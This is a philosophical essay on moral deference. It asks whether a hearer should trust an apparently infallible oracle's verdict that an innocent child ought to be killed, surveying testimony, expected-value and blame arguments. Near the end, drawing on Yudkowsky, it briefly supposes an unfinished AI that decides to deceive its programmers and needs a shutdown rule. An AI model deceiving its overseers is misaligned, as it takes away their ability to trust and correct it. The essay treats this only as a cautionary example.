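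Grundmann also argues that laypeople who relied on their own reasoning in such places would be unlikely to do better. Physicists in Nazi Germany could see that the official rejection of relativity was a fraud, but ordinary people could not. The argument is plausible for physics but much less so for morals, because an ordinary German in 1938 needed no training to see that it was wrong to burn down a neighbour's shop.

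The hearer would have trouble using any of these grounds against the oracle. She knows for certain that its answer horrifies her, just as the patient knows that she is in pain, but that fact about her would settle whether somebody ought to kill the child only if right and wrong depended on her attitudes. Physics and medicine wouldn't help, since a bare yes has no consequences that they could test. Logic might help, although it wouldn't expose a mistaken oracle whose views were consistent. If the oracle had already said that the child was innocent and that nobody ever ought to kill an innocent person, its yes would contradict those answers, and she could conclude, without making any moral judgement, that one of its answers was wrong.

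Other people's opinions look more promising as a counterweight to the oracle. Grundmann allows that even laypeople can outvote an expert. If 1,000 people who are each right slightly more than half the time independently reach the same answer, they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, 23 independent people, each right 60% of the time and all opposed to the killing, would be enough to balance the word of an oracle that errs once in 11,000 answers. But people's moral opinions are seldom independent, and no number of people could outvote an oracle that was certainly infallible. It would also be strange if the hearer could count 23 neighbours' opinions about killing the child but not her own.

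Her best reply is that the oracle may not be an authority on this question. Grundmann makes a similar point about a calculator that displays 2 + 2 = 5. The calculator is better than we are at complicated sums, but perhaps not at simple ones. If so, we may keep trusting our own answer. Likewise, an oracle could be far better than the hearer at judging when to break a promise or start a war, but no better at seeing that it is wrong to kill an innocent child.

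The hearer can also ask how she came to regard the oracle as a moral authority. Grundmann thinks laypeople can recognise experts without knowing the field, by their credentials, their reputation and the opinion of their colleagues. A moral oracle has no such credentials. Hexsel, who defends a narrower form of preemption, doesn't even count most philosophers as authorities on philosophy, because they probably don't hold enough true beliefs about it. If the hearer accepted the oracle because of its moral record, she judged its earlier answers herself, and it is hard to see why she should stop judging when she reaches its answer about the child.

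### The predatory expert

Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), is about experts who abuse their position. One of its cases, which Hexsel describes, is an American gynaecologist who used his expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects, and he assures her that what he is doing is standard practice. This is a claim about gynaecology, on which he is the authority, so preemption seems to require her to believe it.

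Hexsel replies that the patient can reject the doctor's assurance without knowing any medicine. He will say that the procedure is standard whether or not he is assaulting her, so his saying it is no evidence either way. Hexsel adds that preemption applies only when a layperson finds out what an authority believes, and the doctor doesn't believe what he is telling her. This fits Zagzebski's account, since her initial cases are about an authority's beliefs rather than testimony, as McMyler notes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*.

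This is a good reply for the patient, who has seen the doctor behave in a way that needs explaining, but the hearer has only the oracle's yes. That yes could come from an honest oracle, if the verdict is true, or from one that wants the child dead and would say yes regardless. Her main reason for suspecting the second is that the verdict is so unlikely to be true, and under preemption she can't use that reason. She would need separate evidence of a motive, such as learning that the oracle's attendants stood to inherit the child's money.

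### Authorities that explain themselves

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers. At a trial, experts for both sides give evidence and the jurors evaluate it. Nobody tells the jurors to let one expert's word replace their own reasoning, and there would be little point in having a jury if it did. Apollo wanted something like that deference from the jurors who tried Orestes. A good adviser explains clearly, answers objections and listens, and Lackey points out that people can judge these qualities even when they can't tell which expert is right.

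Jäger also emphasises understanding. A teacher usually wants pupils to see which of their reasons are good and where the others go wrong, rather than drop their own reasons and adopt her conclusions. Jäger calls someone who helps people in this way a "Socratic authority", after Socrates, who did it while claiming not to know the answers himself. The oracle is the opposite kind of authority because it has all the answers but doesn't explain them.

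Grundmann replies that people can defer and still try to understand. An amateur mathematician can believe a theorem on an expert's word while trying to prove it himself, and can check his progress by seeing whether his attempts lead to results he already accepts. The hearer could likewise believe the oracle's verdict while trying to work out why it was true. But if she never found a reason to kill the child, preemption would require her to blame her own reasoning and keep believing the verdict.

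The same debate has begun about artificial intelligence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Its reasoning may be impossible to follow, it shows no hesitation, and its successes may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange therefore recommends a total-evidence view, on which a system's output adds to the user's own reasons and doesn't replace them. In practice, users should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, unless

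- the question is outside the area in which people have tested the system;
- there is evidence of bias or of repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Although Lange rejects preemption, these exceptions are close to the ones Grundmann allows, and neither treats the outrageousness of an answer as a reason to reject it. If people had tested the oracle only on tides, the hearer could ignore its verdict on the child under Lange's first exception. If they had tested it thoroughly on moral questions and it had no equal, she would need to point to something it had overlooked. Bayes' rule requires less of her, because she can count the improbability of the verdict against the oracle even if she has no idea where it went wrong.

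## What is missing from a moral belief held only on trust?

Many philosophers think there would be something wrong with the hearer getting her moral views from the oracle, even if she knew it was as reliable about morality as it is about tides.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, compares two phone apps. Google Maps lets him find his way round New York without knowing the streets, and he sees nothing wrong with depending on it. Google Morals, which he made up, answers moral questions. A diner who can't decide whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the animal's suffering can ask the app. Howell assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that the app gives the right ones, but relying on it still seems wrong to him.

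Philosophers who share this reaction are called *pessimists* about moral testimony. *Optimists* think accepting a moral claim on a reliable person's word is no worse than accepting any other claim that way. Sreenivasan (2023) points out that even defenders of moral deference usually accept there is some objection to it, and try to explain what the objection is.

The problem with a moral belief held only on trust can't just be that other people might mislead us. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But he might also have forgotten his values and learn that he used to think abortion was wrong. Howell finds it odd for him to readopt that belief, even though his earlier self had no motive to deceive him.

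Some moral deference seems worse than the rest. Suppose a woman's parents want to know if they were good parents, and she asks her priest whether to lie. She may only need help weighing honesty against respect for them, both of which she already values. Adopting a new value because the priest holds it would be stranger. Howell calls this *foundational* deference and finds it the most troubling kind. Believing the oracle about the child would be foundational deference, unless the death served some purpose the hearer already cared about.

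### What do non-philosophers think?

The debate starts from philosophers' intuitions about moral deference, so it matters whether other people share them. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, surveyed 301 people online. Some were asked about whether a painting was large, others whether it was beautiful, and others whether an action was immoral. They imagined learning this either only from a friend or only from firsthand experience. They rated whether they would know it, and whether it was legitimate to form an opinion that way, on scales from −100 to 100.

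| Average rating | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, firsthand | 46 | 37 | 53 |
| Knowledge, friend's word | 47 | −22 | −38 |
| Legitimacy, firsthand | 47 | 31 | 56 |
| Legitimacy, friend's word | −1 | −32 | −48 |

People thought that a friend's word gave them knowledge of a painting's size just as well as their own eyes did, but they did not think it gave them moral knowledge. Ratings of legitimacy also fell more for morality (63 points) than for size (48 points) when the source was a friend, but the difference between those falls was not statistically significant.

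Andow did not tell respondents that the friend was reliable. Somebody who trusts friends about the size of a painting but thinks they are often wrong about morality would give the same answers, and might still be happy to use Google Morals.

*Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) reports a study of about 900 Americans. Some read a story, adapted from the philosopher Alison Hills, about Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. A friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In one version she takes the friend's word and becomes a vegetarian, and in the other she thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion. The remaining participants read about Eleanor learning from a friend that meat cooks best on a searing pan. Brick told participants that the friend was normally trustworthy and reliable.

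People rated how they felt about Eleanor on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave her 4.11 if she deferred to her friend about the morality of eating meat and 4.81 if she thought for herself. When the question was about cooking, the average was 4.94 in both cases. So the intuition against moral deference isn't confined to philosophers, but it is mild. The midpoint of the scale was 4, so on average people felt roughly neutral about Eleanor's moral deference. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because only the moral story says that she asked her friend "rather than thinking further", and readers may have rated her lower because she seemed lazy.

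### Knowing why

In 2009 Hills argued that deference leaves out *moral understanding*, a grasp of the reasons that make a moral claim true. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and supply the reasons if she is told only that it is wrong. She can do the same for similar acts. A user of Google Morals who learns that it is wrong to hurt animals that cannot reason may not know whether it is also wrong to hurt animals with no conception of themselves.

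Hills thinks that people need moral understanding to have good character and to act well in the fullest sense, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She concludes that adults have strong reasons not to defer about morality, though she allows exceptions.

Robert Hopkins had reached a similar conclusion in 2007. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, explains that Hopkins calls this kind of view *unusability* pessimism because it objects to using moral knowledge that comes from testimony, not to getting it. On this view, people should grasp the moral grounds for their moral beliefs. Fileva draws a comparison with peer review, in which one of a manuscript's two reviewers knows that the other is a better judge. She would probably be right if she copied the other's verdict, but she still shouldn't do it.

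The reviewer's rule has an obvious purpose, since an editor who asks for two opinions wants them to be independent. A norm against moral deference also needs a purpose, and it must allow exceptions. Howell says that a sociopath should often defer, and so should anyone facing an emergency.

A patient hearer might get a good deal of understanding from the oracle. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a lie can affect whether it is wrong. She could ask about all 1,024 combinations. She could then judge any new lie correctly and say which features made the difference, but she would still be taking it on trust that those features matter.

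She would be rather like Urkel, one of Howell's characters, who has studied ethics so thoroughly that he can work out and explain what any set of moral principles implies. But he has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals whether unnecessary pain is bad and whether to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and reasons from the answers. He can explain his moral views as well as most of us can, but something still seems badly wrong with him. Ursula, another of Howell's characters, is poor at explaining her actions and at following other people's explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell finds her admirable.

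Fileva makes a related objection using trolley problems, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody sacrifices one. Most people think the sacrifice is right in some versions and wrong in others, and philosophers have struggled to explain the difference. Yet few philosophers object to people relying on their intuitions about these cases. If people may rely on an intuition they don't understand, a lack of understanding can't be what makes deference unacceptable.

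### Character and feeling

Howell's own explanation is that a belief held on trust is cut off from the rest of a person's character. A generous woman believes that she ought to give, wants to give, and is pleased when she has. Someone who learns from an app that strangers' basic needs matter as much as her own may still feel nothing for strangers, or resent every donation. Howell compares her to a person who accepts an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but has no wish to hear it.

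Having to ask a moral question can also reveal a fault that was already there. Someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad must lack feelings that most people have, whereas nobody thinks less of someone for not knowing the way from New York to Boston.

Howell's main example is Gary, who distrusts his moral intuitions and lacks the patience to study ethics. He looks up every moral question on Google Morals and follows the answer. He has one important virtue, because he wants to do the right thing and takes trouble to find out what it is. But if he gives money away, he does it because he is following the app, not because he is generous.

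Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, objects that we can't use virtue to decide when to defer. If Gary would hurt people by trusting his own judgement, then it is right for him to look things up, and doing so out of concern for those people is virtuous. Howell can accept most of this. He thinks people in Gary's position should often defer, and that the fault is in the person who needs to defer, not in deferring.

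Fletcher points out that "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a normal answer to someone looking for a stadium, but "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke. It is just as odd to say that a painting is beautiful because Ruth said so, although that judgement doesn't involve moral understanding. Fletcher's explanation starts from feelings such as guilt, anger and resentment, which are hard to form on someone's say-so. People resent a colleague for something the colleague has done, such as leaving them with all the work. They can't resent the colleague just because Ruth tells them that resentment would be appropriate.

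Some philosophers think that moral judgements are attitudes of this kind. If so, the hearer could hardly make a moral judgement on the oracle's word. Fletcher's explanation is meant to be acceptable to moral realists too, but it still faces one of Fileva's counterexamples. A woman may see that a calamity in a distant country is morally terrible without being upset by it. Her lack of feeling may be a pity, but nobody says that she formed her belief in the wrong way.

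With the monstrous verdict, the hearer's feeling would be opposed to her belief rather than missing. Even if she came to believe that somebody ought to kill the child, she would probably still be horrified. We would think worse of her if her horror vanished as soon as the oracle answered.

### Being true to oneself

In 2017 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that moral deference bothers people because they value authenticity. They admire those who are true to themselves, and someone who borrows her moral views doesn't seem to be. Psychologists have proposed that people see a person's moral outlook as central to who that person is. If so, taking a moral belief from a friend would seem very different from taking a recipe.

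Brick designed the Eleanor experiments to test this idea. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Eleanor was being true to herself. She scored 5.09 when she thought about the morality of meat for herself and 3.59 when she deferred. For cooking, the scores were 5.60 and 4.85. The authenticity ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the fall in how people felt about Eleanor when she deferred on the moral question. An earlier experiment with 451 people gave a similar result.

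This fits Mogensen's suggestion, but people may have called Eleanor inauthentic partly because they disapproved of her. Participants who thought eating meat was wrong were more likely to say she was being true to herself, which suggests that approval of her conclusion affected their answers.

Mogensen does not think this explanation justifies the unease. He doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives philosophical scrutiny, so he takes his explanation to support optimism. Fileva also thinks that moral considerations easily outweigh authenticity. We don't excuse a cruel man because his cruelty is sincere. If Google Morals would make him kinder, authenticity is a poor reason for him not to use it.

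### Ordinary moral advice

Optimists can point out that people take moral advice all the time. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) gives everyday examples. An engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more towards the wedding than the bride's. A journalist going to a dangerous place wonders whether avoiding her family's questions would amount to lying. A girl called Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. They all ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and nobody would think this strange.

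Sliwa gives two reasons for asking a friend. The friend may be better at this kind of judgement, as someone who grew up with many siblings may be more sensitive to unfairness, or those who ask may suspect that they are biased. The couple would save money if the answer were yes, and Susan doesn't want to think badly of her friends. Susan can know that she is biased without knowing by how much, so if she tries to correct for it she may end up treating harmless jokes as bullying. Similarly, a doctor might ask a colleague to read an X-ray because the colleague has seen more of them or because the patient is a friend. Sliwa concludes that testimony supports moral beliefs in the same way that it supports other beliefs.

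Hills would reply that taking advice differs from deferring, because people who take advice use it to guide their own thinking, whereas people who defer simply believe what they are told. But if Susan goes on thinking after her friend has answered, she may talk herself out of an unwelcome conclusion. People also think critically about non-moral testimony. If a trusted doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, nobody would simply believe the doctor.

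Sliwa has other explanations for the cases that seem odd. In one case, a man sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child. The case is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Given that he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. A sexist who needs a friend to tell him that women are as intelligent as men is disturbing in the same way, though his question is about a non-moral fact.

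Eleanor's question about meat is different, because reasonable people disagree about it. Another friend might have told her the opposite, so one friend's word isn't enough. One expert's word wouldn't be enough either if she owned a painting that some experts attributed to Monet and others called a fake. Other people have bad reasons for asking, like the daughter who consults her mother about every hard moral decision so that she can blame her mother if it goes wrong.

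These explanations don't cover everything that bothers pessimists about Google Morals. If Eleanor knew that the app was reliable, her friends' disagreement would no longer matter, and she might not be missing anything obvious or looking for someone to blame. Sliwa's view implies that she may then rely on the app's answer about meat. Fileva objects that we expect more of people on moral questions. If you can't be bothered to work out a tip, you can let a friend do it, but that isn't an acceptable reason to let her work out whether a war is just.

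### A belief still on trust twenty years later

Knutzen thinks both sides are partly right. There is a presumption against moral deference, but good enough reasons can override it. There is no such presumption for ordinary facts. Knutzen also thinks that what sustains a moral belief matters more than how it begins. If a friend tells you where arctic foxes live, you can go on believing it for the rest of your life just because she said so. If she tells you that it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction, you may believe that on her word too, but Knutzen finds it disappointing if her word is still your only reason twenty years later.

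This helps to explain why Sliwa's examples seem harmless. The couple are asking a single question, and nothing stops them from thinking about fairness later. It also explains why somebody who is right to defer may still be uneasy about it, since the reasons for the presumption remain even when stronger reasons outweigh them.

Knutzen gives four such reasons. First, people owe each other justifications. If a vegetarian can explain why she won't eat meat only by telling us how wise her friend Sam is, we don't learn what is wrong with eating meat. Second, societies correct their moral mistakes more easily when many people think independently. Third, moral rules apply to everyone and carry heavy penalties, so it is better if people can see the point of them. Fourth, people who take too many conclusions from others become worse at moral reasoning, because they don't learn how the conclusions are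 connected.

The second reason is much weaker if the source is an infallible oracle. Independent thinkers are useful because they can catch an error before everybody copies it, but an infallible oracle makes no errors. The same point partly weakens Fileva's explanation of the unease. She thinks we expect everyone to help steer the community, and one of her arguments for this is that a trusted authority may turn out to be selfish or unwise.

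Her other argument, about dignity, draws on Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens has spent his life trusting the judgement of his employer, Lord Darlington, who turned out to be badly wrong. He says that Lord Darlington at least chose his own path, whereas "I can't even say I made my own mistakes." If Stevens had served an infallible master, he would have had no mistakes to regret, but he could not have taken much credit for being right.

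### Reject the verdict, or regret needing it?

None of these defects is evidence that a verdict is false. Eleanor's belief about meat is no less likely to be true because she can't explain it, because she feels nothing for the animals, or because it doesn't reflect who she is. People who know a moral answer only from a reliable source are missing something valuable, but they would not get it by believing the opposite.

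However, failing to see a reason for the oracle's answer can be evidence that the oracle is wrong. Suppose the hearer has made a promise and thinks it equally likely that she must keep it or may break it. The oracle, which has a 1 in 11,000 chance of being wrong, tells her she may break it. She looks for a reason and finds none. If she would find one nine times out of ten when the oracle was right, and never when it was wrong, her failure is ten times as likely if the oracle was wrong. The chance of a mistake rises to about 1 in 1,100, which is still much too small to justify rejecting the answer.

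Because she doesn't understand why the answer is right, she also can't tell which of her other promises she may break. She should apply the answer only to the promise she asked about, and ask again about the next one.

Fletcher's explanation comes closest to showing that a person could not accept the oracle's verdict at all. If moral judgements are partly feelings, someone who relies only on trust may manage just a half-hearted version of the judgement. But finding the oracle hard to believe would give her no reason to think it mistaken.

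In *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, the philosopher Jonathan Matheson (2017) suggests that people can avoid some of the loss by wrestling with important questions themselves, which he says makes their lives go better. He wants his philosophy students to do this, and thinks he would be failing them if he just told them the answers. But because they are beginners, they may still have to defer afterwards to people who know more.

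The hearer can do the same with most of the oracle's moral answers. She can think about the question before she asks and, like Grundmann's amateur mathematician, keep looking for the reasons afterwards. If she never finds them, she can regret that she had to be told. But if she rejects the answer just because she had to be told, she will almost certainly be wrong, and she still won't understand the question.

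## When is it right to act on a verdict whose reasons one cannot see?

If the hearer rejects a moral answer from the oracle because she would rather work it out for herself, she may wrong somebody else. Enoch (2014) starts from this risk in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. According to the abstract, people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of their own wrongdoing, so they must sometimes defer to a moral expert.

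*Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* (Dowding, 2023) quotes Enoch's main example. Whenever a war breaks out, an Israeli man supports it at first, as most of the public does, and within a few weeks he is often ashamed of it. His colleague Alon condemns these wars from the first day. Now another war has begun. The man thinks it seems justified, Alon says it isn't, and the man has the deciding vote on whether to fund it. He knows all the relevant non-moral facts that Alon knows. Enoch thinks the man should vote against the war, because following his own judgement would put people at a "higher-than-need risk of being wronged".

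Suppose someone has to make 100 decisions, and each mistake would wrong one person. She would get 20% of them wrong, and an adviser would get 5% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree 23 times, and the adviser will be right in 19 of those cases. She will wrong 20 people if she always relies on her own judgement and five if she always defers. It would be hard to justify wronging 15 more people by saying that she wanted to make up her own mind.

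Even Howell, who thinks moral deference is always a second-best way to learn something, allows that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh the value of not deferring. Knutzen agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks people need to defer only when a decision is urgent. Otherwise they can suspend judgement and keep thinking, which the man with the deciding vote doesn't have time to do.

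Dowding accepts that the man should vote against the war but denies that the man is deferring to Alon's moral knowledge. Dowding thinks the man expects to come to agree with Alon, as he has before, because Alon stays calm when other people are carried away. The argument about risk still holds, since the people in danger benefit just as much from Alon's calmness as they would from moral expertise. But on this reading the example is less useful to the oracle's hearer, who has no reason to expect that she will ever agree with killing the child.

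### What a mistake would cost

Counting mistakes is enough only if they are all equally serious. If the 19 mistakes the adviser would correct are unsent thank-you letters, and one of the four it would add is a killing, it would be better not to defer.

To allow for this, let p be the hearer's credence in a verdict, G the good she would do by obeying it if it is true, and H the harm she would do if it is false. Obeying is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

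G/H > (1 − p)/p

Her credence that somebody ought to kill the child was 1.1%, so the good would have to be about 90 times the harm. Her other possible credences give very different results.

| Credence that somebody ought to kill the child | Good required, as a multiple of the harm |
|---|---|
| 1.1%, by Bayes' rule | 90 |
| 9%, if she also doubts both her own moral judgement and the oracle's | 10 |
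| 85%, if she doubts only her own | 0.18 |
| 99.99%, if the oracle's word replaces her reasons | 0.0001 |

Even 85% confidence may not be enough to act on. If killing a child by mistake would be 100 times as bad as sparing one by mistake, she should refuse unless she is more than 99% sure. She also has a reason to wait, since she can change her mind after sparing the child but, as Apollo told the jury, can't undo a death.

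The oracle's yes doesn't tell her how much good the killing would do. Suppose she asks, and it replies that 1,000 people will die if the child lives. If her credence stayed at 1.1%, the formula would now favour killing the child, because saving 1,000 lives is more than 90 times as good as taking one is bad. This is worrying because anyone who wanted the child dead could overcome her doubts by naming a large enough number, unless she became more sceptical as the numbers grew.

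### When the oracle forbids something

Suppose the oracle says that it is wrong to eat honey, which the hearer had always thought harmless, and her credence in this is also 1.1%. Giving up honey would be a small inconvenience. If eating it is a serious wrong, it could easily be 90 times as bad as that inconvenience. So she could reasonably give up honey while thinking that the oracle is almost certainly mistaken.

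*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) discusses a similar example from the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans. They would work equally well, but plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that plan B is permissible, while four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to look into their reasons. It seems very wrong of him to choose plan A just to save some paperwork.

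Obeying a prohibition can do serious harm. If an oracle wrongly said that using antibiotics was immoral, people who obeyed would die of infections. But some demands are worth meeting even when one thinks they are probably mistaken. The landowner whom the oracle told to free his bondmen risked losing a good deal of money needlessly if he obeyed, but he risked wrongly keeping people in bondage if he refused. He should probably have freed them even if he thought there was only a one in ten chance that he had a duty to.

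Sometimes there is no safe option. Weatherson, crediting Moller, points out that a legislator who bans meat to be on the safe side also takes a moral risk, because the ban may interfere with people's liberty for no good reason.

### Should people hedge against moral mistakes?

Weatherson argues that people should be cautious when they are unsure of the facts, but not when they are unsure about morality. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure that it contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic, so using it would be seriously wrong. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in this example, that it is permissible, but she isn't certain. Ordering the tofu just in case would be what philosophers call *moral hedging*. Weatherson thinks she may eat the steak.

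Weatherson argues against the principle that would require Martha to order the tofu, which says that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. Someone who was sure of this principle, and almost sure that eating meat was permissible, could work out that eating meat was wrong for her, because it might be wrong and eating tofu couldn't be. So nobody who accepted the principle could coherently have only small doubts about eating meat, which Weatherson finds absurd. The formula for G and H avoids this problem, because it allows people to take a small moral risk when enough depends on it.

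Weatherson's main argument is about motives. Martha doesn't care more about the cow than about her dinner, and in this example she has no duty to. Her only reason for ordering the tofu would be a wish to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this *moral fetishism*. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't also need to think that rescuing children is right.

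Weatherson therefore asks why four members of Frank's committee object to plan A. If they know of some harm that Frank hasn't heard about, he is taking a factual risk, like Carla, and should choose plan B. But if everyone knows the same facts and the four hold a different moral theory, Weatherson thinks Frank can ignore them.

This distinction may hardly matter for the oracle's hearer. If nine-tenths of her 1.1% credence comes from the possibility of a plague or some other hidden disaster, Weatherson would let her count that part, about 1%. The good would then have to be about 100 times the harm instead of 90 times.

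Sepielli (2016) replies that people can hedge without being motivated by rightness as such, that this motive isn't bad anyway, and that the quality of someone's motives doesn't settle whether hedging is right. The last point is the most persuasive, because a patient who would have suffered under plan A is better off with plan B whatever Frank's motives were. Hicks argues in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* that hedging can itself be a proper response to moral reasons when people are uncertain. Hicks also remarks that refusing to hedge because it would make one's action less morally worthy is somewhat fetishistic. Someone who refused for this reason would put her own moral record ahead of other people's safety, much like someone who refuses to defer so that she can think for herself.

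A harder problem for hedgers is that they disagree about how to hedge. Weatherson describes Ted Lockhart's proposal to do whatever is most probably permissible and Andrew Sepielli's to do whatever has the highest expected moral value. If the oracle has said that 1,000 people will die and the hearer's credence is 1.1%, she should spare the child on Lockhart's proposal and kill the child on Sepielli's. She could look for a further principle to choose between them, but she might be uncertain about that one too. Weatherson concludes that every theory must eventually apply to people a standard they may sincerely reject, and that the standard might as well be what is actually right. By that standard, the hearer ought to kill the child if killing the child is right, but she consulted the oracle to find out whether it is.

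### Is "the oracle told me" an excuse?

Suppose the hearer obeys and the oracle was wrong. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, argues that a false moral belief never excuses a wrong act, although a false belief about the facts can. Anne is not to blame for Bill's death if she puts poison in his coffee thinking it is sugar, with no reason to suspect otherwise. Carl works for a Mafia family and thinks loyalty is the only moral value of any importance. If he kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay for "protection", he is plainly to blame, even though he believes he has done his duty.

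Harman explains that Anne doesn't know she is poisoning anyone, whereas Carl knows he is killing an innocent man for money. People are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what matters. Carl may care a great deal about doing his duty, but not enough about the shopkeeper's life. The hearer would also know that she was killing an innocent child, so by this standard her sincere belief that it was her duty would not excuse her.

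Harman sees a difficulty here, because she also thinks that people can learn moral truths from others. In one of her examples, a teacher, Kevin, asks an experienced colleague, Lois, whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home. Lois emails back that failing the student would be wrong, without explaining why, and Kevin now knows that it would be wrong. But if Lois's word can give Kevin knowledge, it seems it could also, on another occasion, give him a justified but false belief. It also seems unfair to blame him for acting on a justified belief. If so, false moral beliefs can sometimes excuse people after all.

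Harman tentatively proposes that false moral testimony never justifies believing it, because ordinary life provides too much evidence against it. Carl knows from his own pain that pain is bad, and from his own plans that it matters whether a person survives. True testimony agrees with such evidence, so it can give people knowledge. Harman admits that people who try hard to get morality right may still fail to see what their evidence supports.

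Harman's view is difficult to reconcile with the calculation of how far to trust the oracle. If the hearer could reasonably be 85% confident in the verdict, and the verdict was false, then her evidence supported a false moral claim. Harman would have to say that she had given too little weight to everything she knew about children and death. That may be true, but it would be surprising if no record, however long, could outweigh that evidence when the oracle was wrong.

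Harman's solution covers only purely moral claims, so whether the hearer is excused may depend on what she took the oracle to mean. If she reasonably concluded that the child was about to start a plague, she was mistaken about a fact, as Anne was, and may not be to blame. But she has no such excuse if she concluded that it is sometimes right to kill innocent children for no further reason.

Russell (2020), reviewing Weatherson's later book *Normative Externalism*, proposes a more lenient standard. Someone who does the best he can with the evidence he has and the evidence he should have is not to blame for a wrong act. Russell doesn't think this excuses Robespierre, who sent people to the guillotine during the French Revolution on flimsy pretexts. The standard might excuse someone who had questioned the oracle for months and looked for every other explanation of its answer, but not someone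 who acted on its first yes.

### A rule made in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposes avoiding calculation by adopting rules against doing certain things, even when they seem right. One rule in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions* is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because "it's far more likely that you've made a mistake" than that the murder is right.

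Suppose 1,000 people each become convinced that they ought to kill somebody innocent, and one of them is right. If they all act on their convictions, there will be 999 wrongful killings. If they all follow a rule against killing innocent people, there will be none, but the person who was right will fail to do what he should. The rule is better unless the justified killing would do more than 999 times as much good as the average wrongful killing does harm. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones, but it is easy to think of people who have killed for a cause and been wrong.

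Yudkowsky gives two reasons why such convictions are so often mistaken. The first is that humans run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that evolution has left people inclined to believe that whatever benefits them is for the common good. The second is that some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding never thought of.

Yudkowsky warns that if people include these dangers in their calculations and then do whatever still comes out best, the same faults may affect the new calculation too. The hearer calculated in a similar way when she allowed for the oracle's mistakes and her own. People should instead adopt their rules before they are tempted to break them. Yudkowsky compares this to a rule that programmers might give an unfinished AI: if it ever decides that it should deceive them, it must shut itself down without reconsidering, because the decision probably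 means that something has gone wrong with its goals.

A rule against trusting one's own convictions may not cover a conviction that came from an oracle. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a companion essay, Yudkowsky says that such rules are for humans, and that he wouldn't recommend them to a society of AIs that judged probabilities accurately. An infallible oracle doesn't have human biases, and the hearer gains nothing from the child's death. But the hearer is human, and she could have been wrong when she decided that the oracle was reliable about morality or that she had understood its answer.

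The rule also protects her from impostors. If everyone knows that she will kill on the oracle's word, her neighbours can get rid of their enemies by bribing whoever brings her its answers. Suppose one answer in a million is a true demand for a killing, and one in 10,000 is a forged demand once people know her policy. She will then receive about 100 forged demands for every true one. Nobody has any reason to forge these demands if everyone knows she will always refuse them. She could still follow the oracle's advice about honey, since an impostor would gain little by keeping her from eating it.

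### When the oracle was right

The rule has a drawback, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a story from the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, to destroy a shipment of heavy water that Germany needed for its atomic research. The ferry's watchman found them but agreed to ignore them when they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission, so he thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank, eighteen people died, and the German atomic weapons programme was effectively over. Yudkowsky thinks that Germany very probably wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did, even though a strict rule against killing innocent people who have helped you would have forbidden it.

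If the oracle is right about the child, a hearer who follows the rule will do wrong, and other people may die because of it. If she was certain that the oracle was infallible, she couldn't defend herself by saying that such convictions are usually mistaken. Her only defence would be that nobody can be that certain. Yudkowsky considers a similar reply to philosophers who ask whether to push one person in front of a train to save five, but says it seems to him like a dodge. He also doubts that any rule should bind people no matter what they learn.

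The hearer can make her rule less harmful by asking the oracle more questions. If it says that the child will start a plague, she can ask whether quarantining the child for a month would prevent it.

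## If the oracle reports the moral truth, must one's own values give way?

Asking about a quarantine helps only if the child's death would prevent something terrible. Suppose the oracle says that the death would prevent nothing but is right anyway, and the hearer is somehow convinced. She may still wonder why she should care about what is right if it is so horrible.

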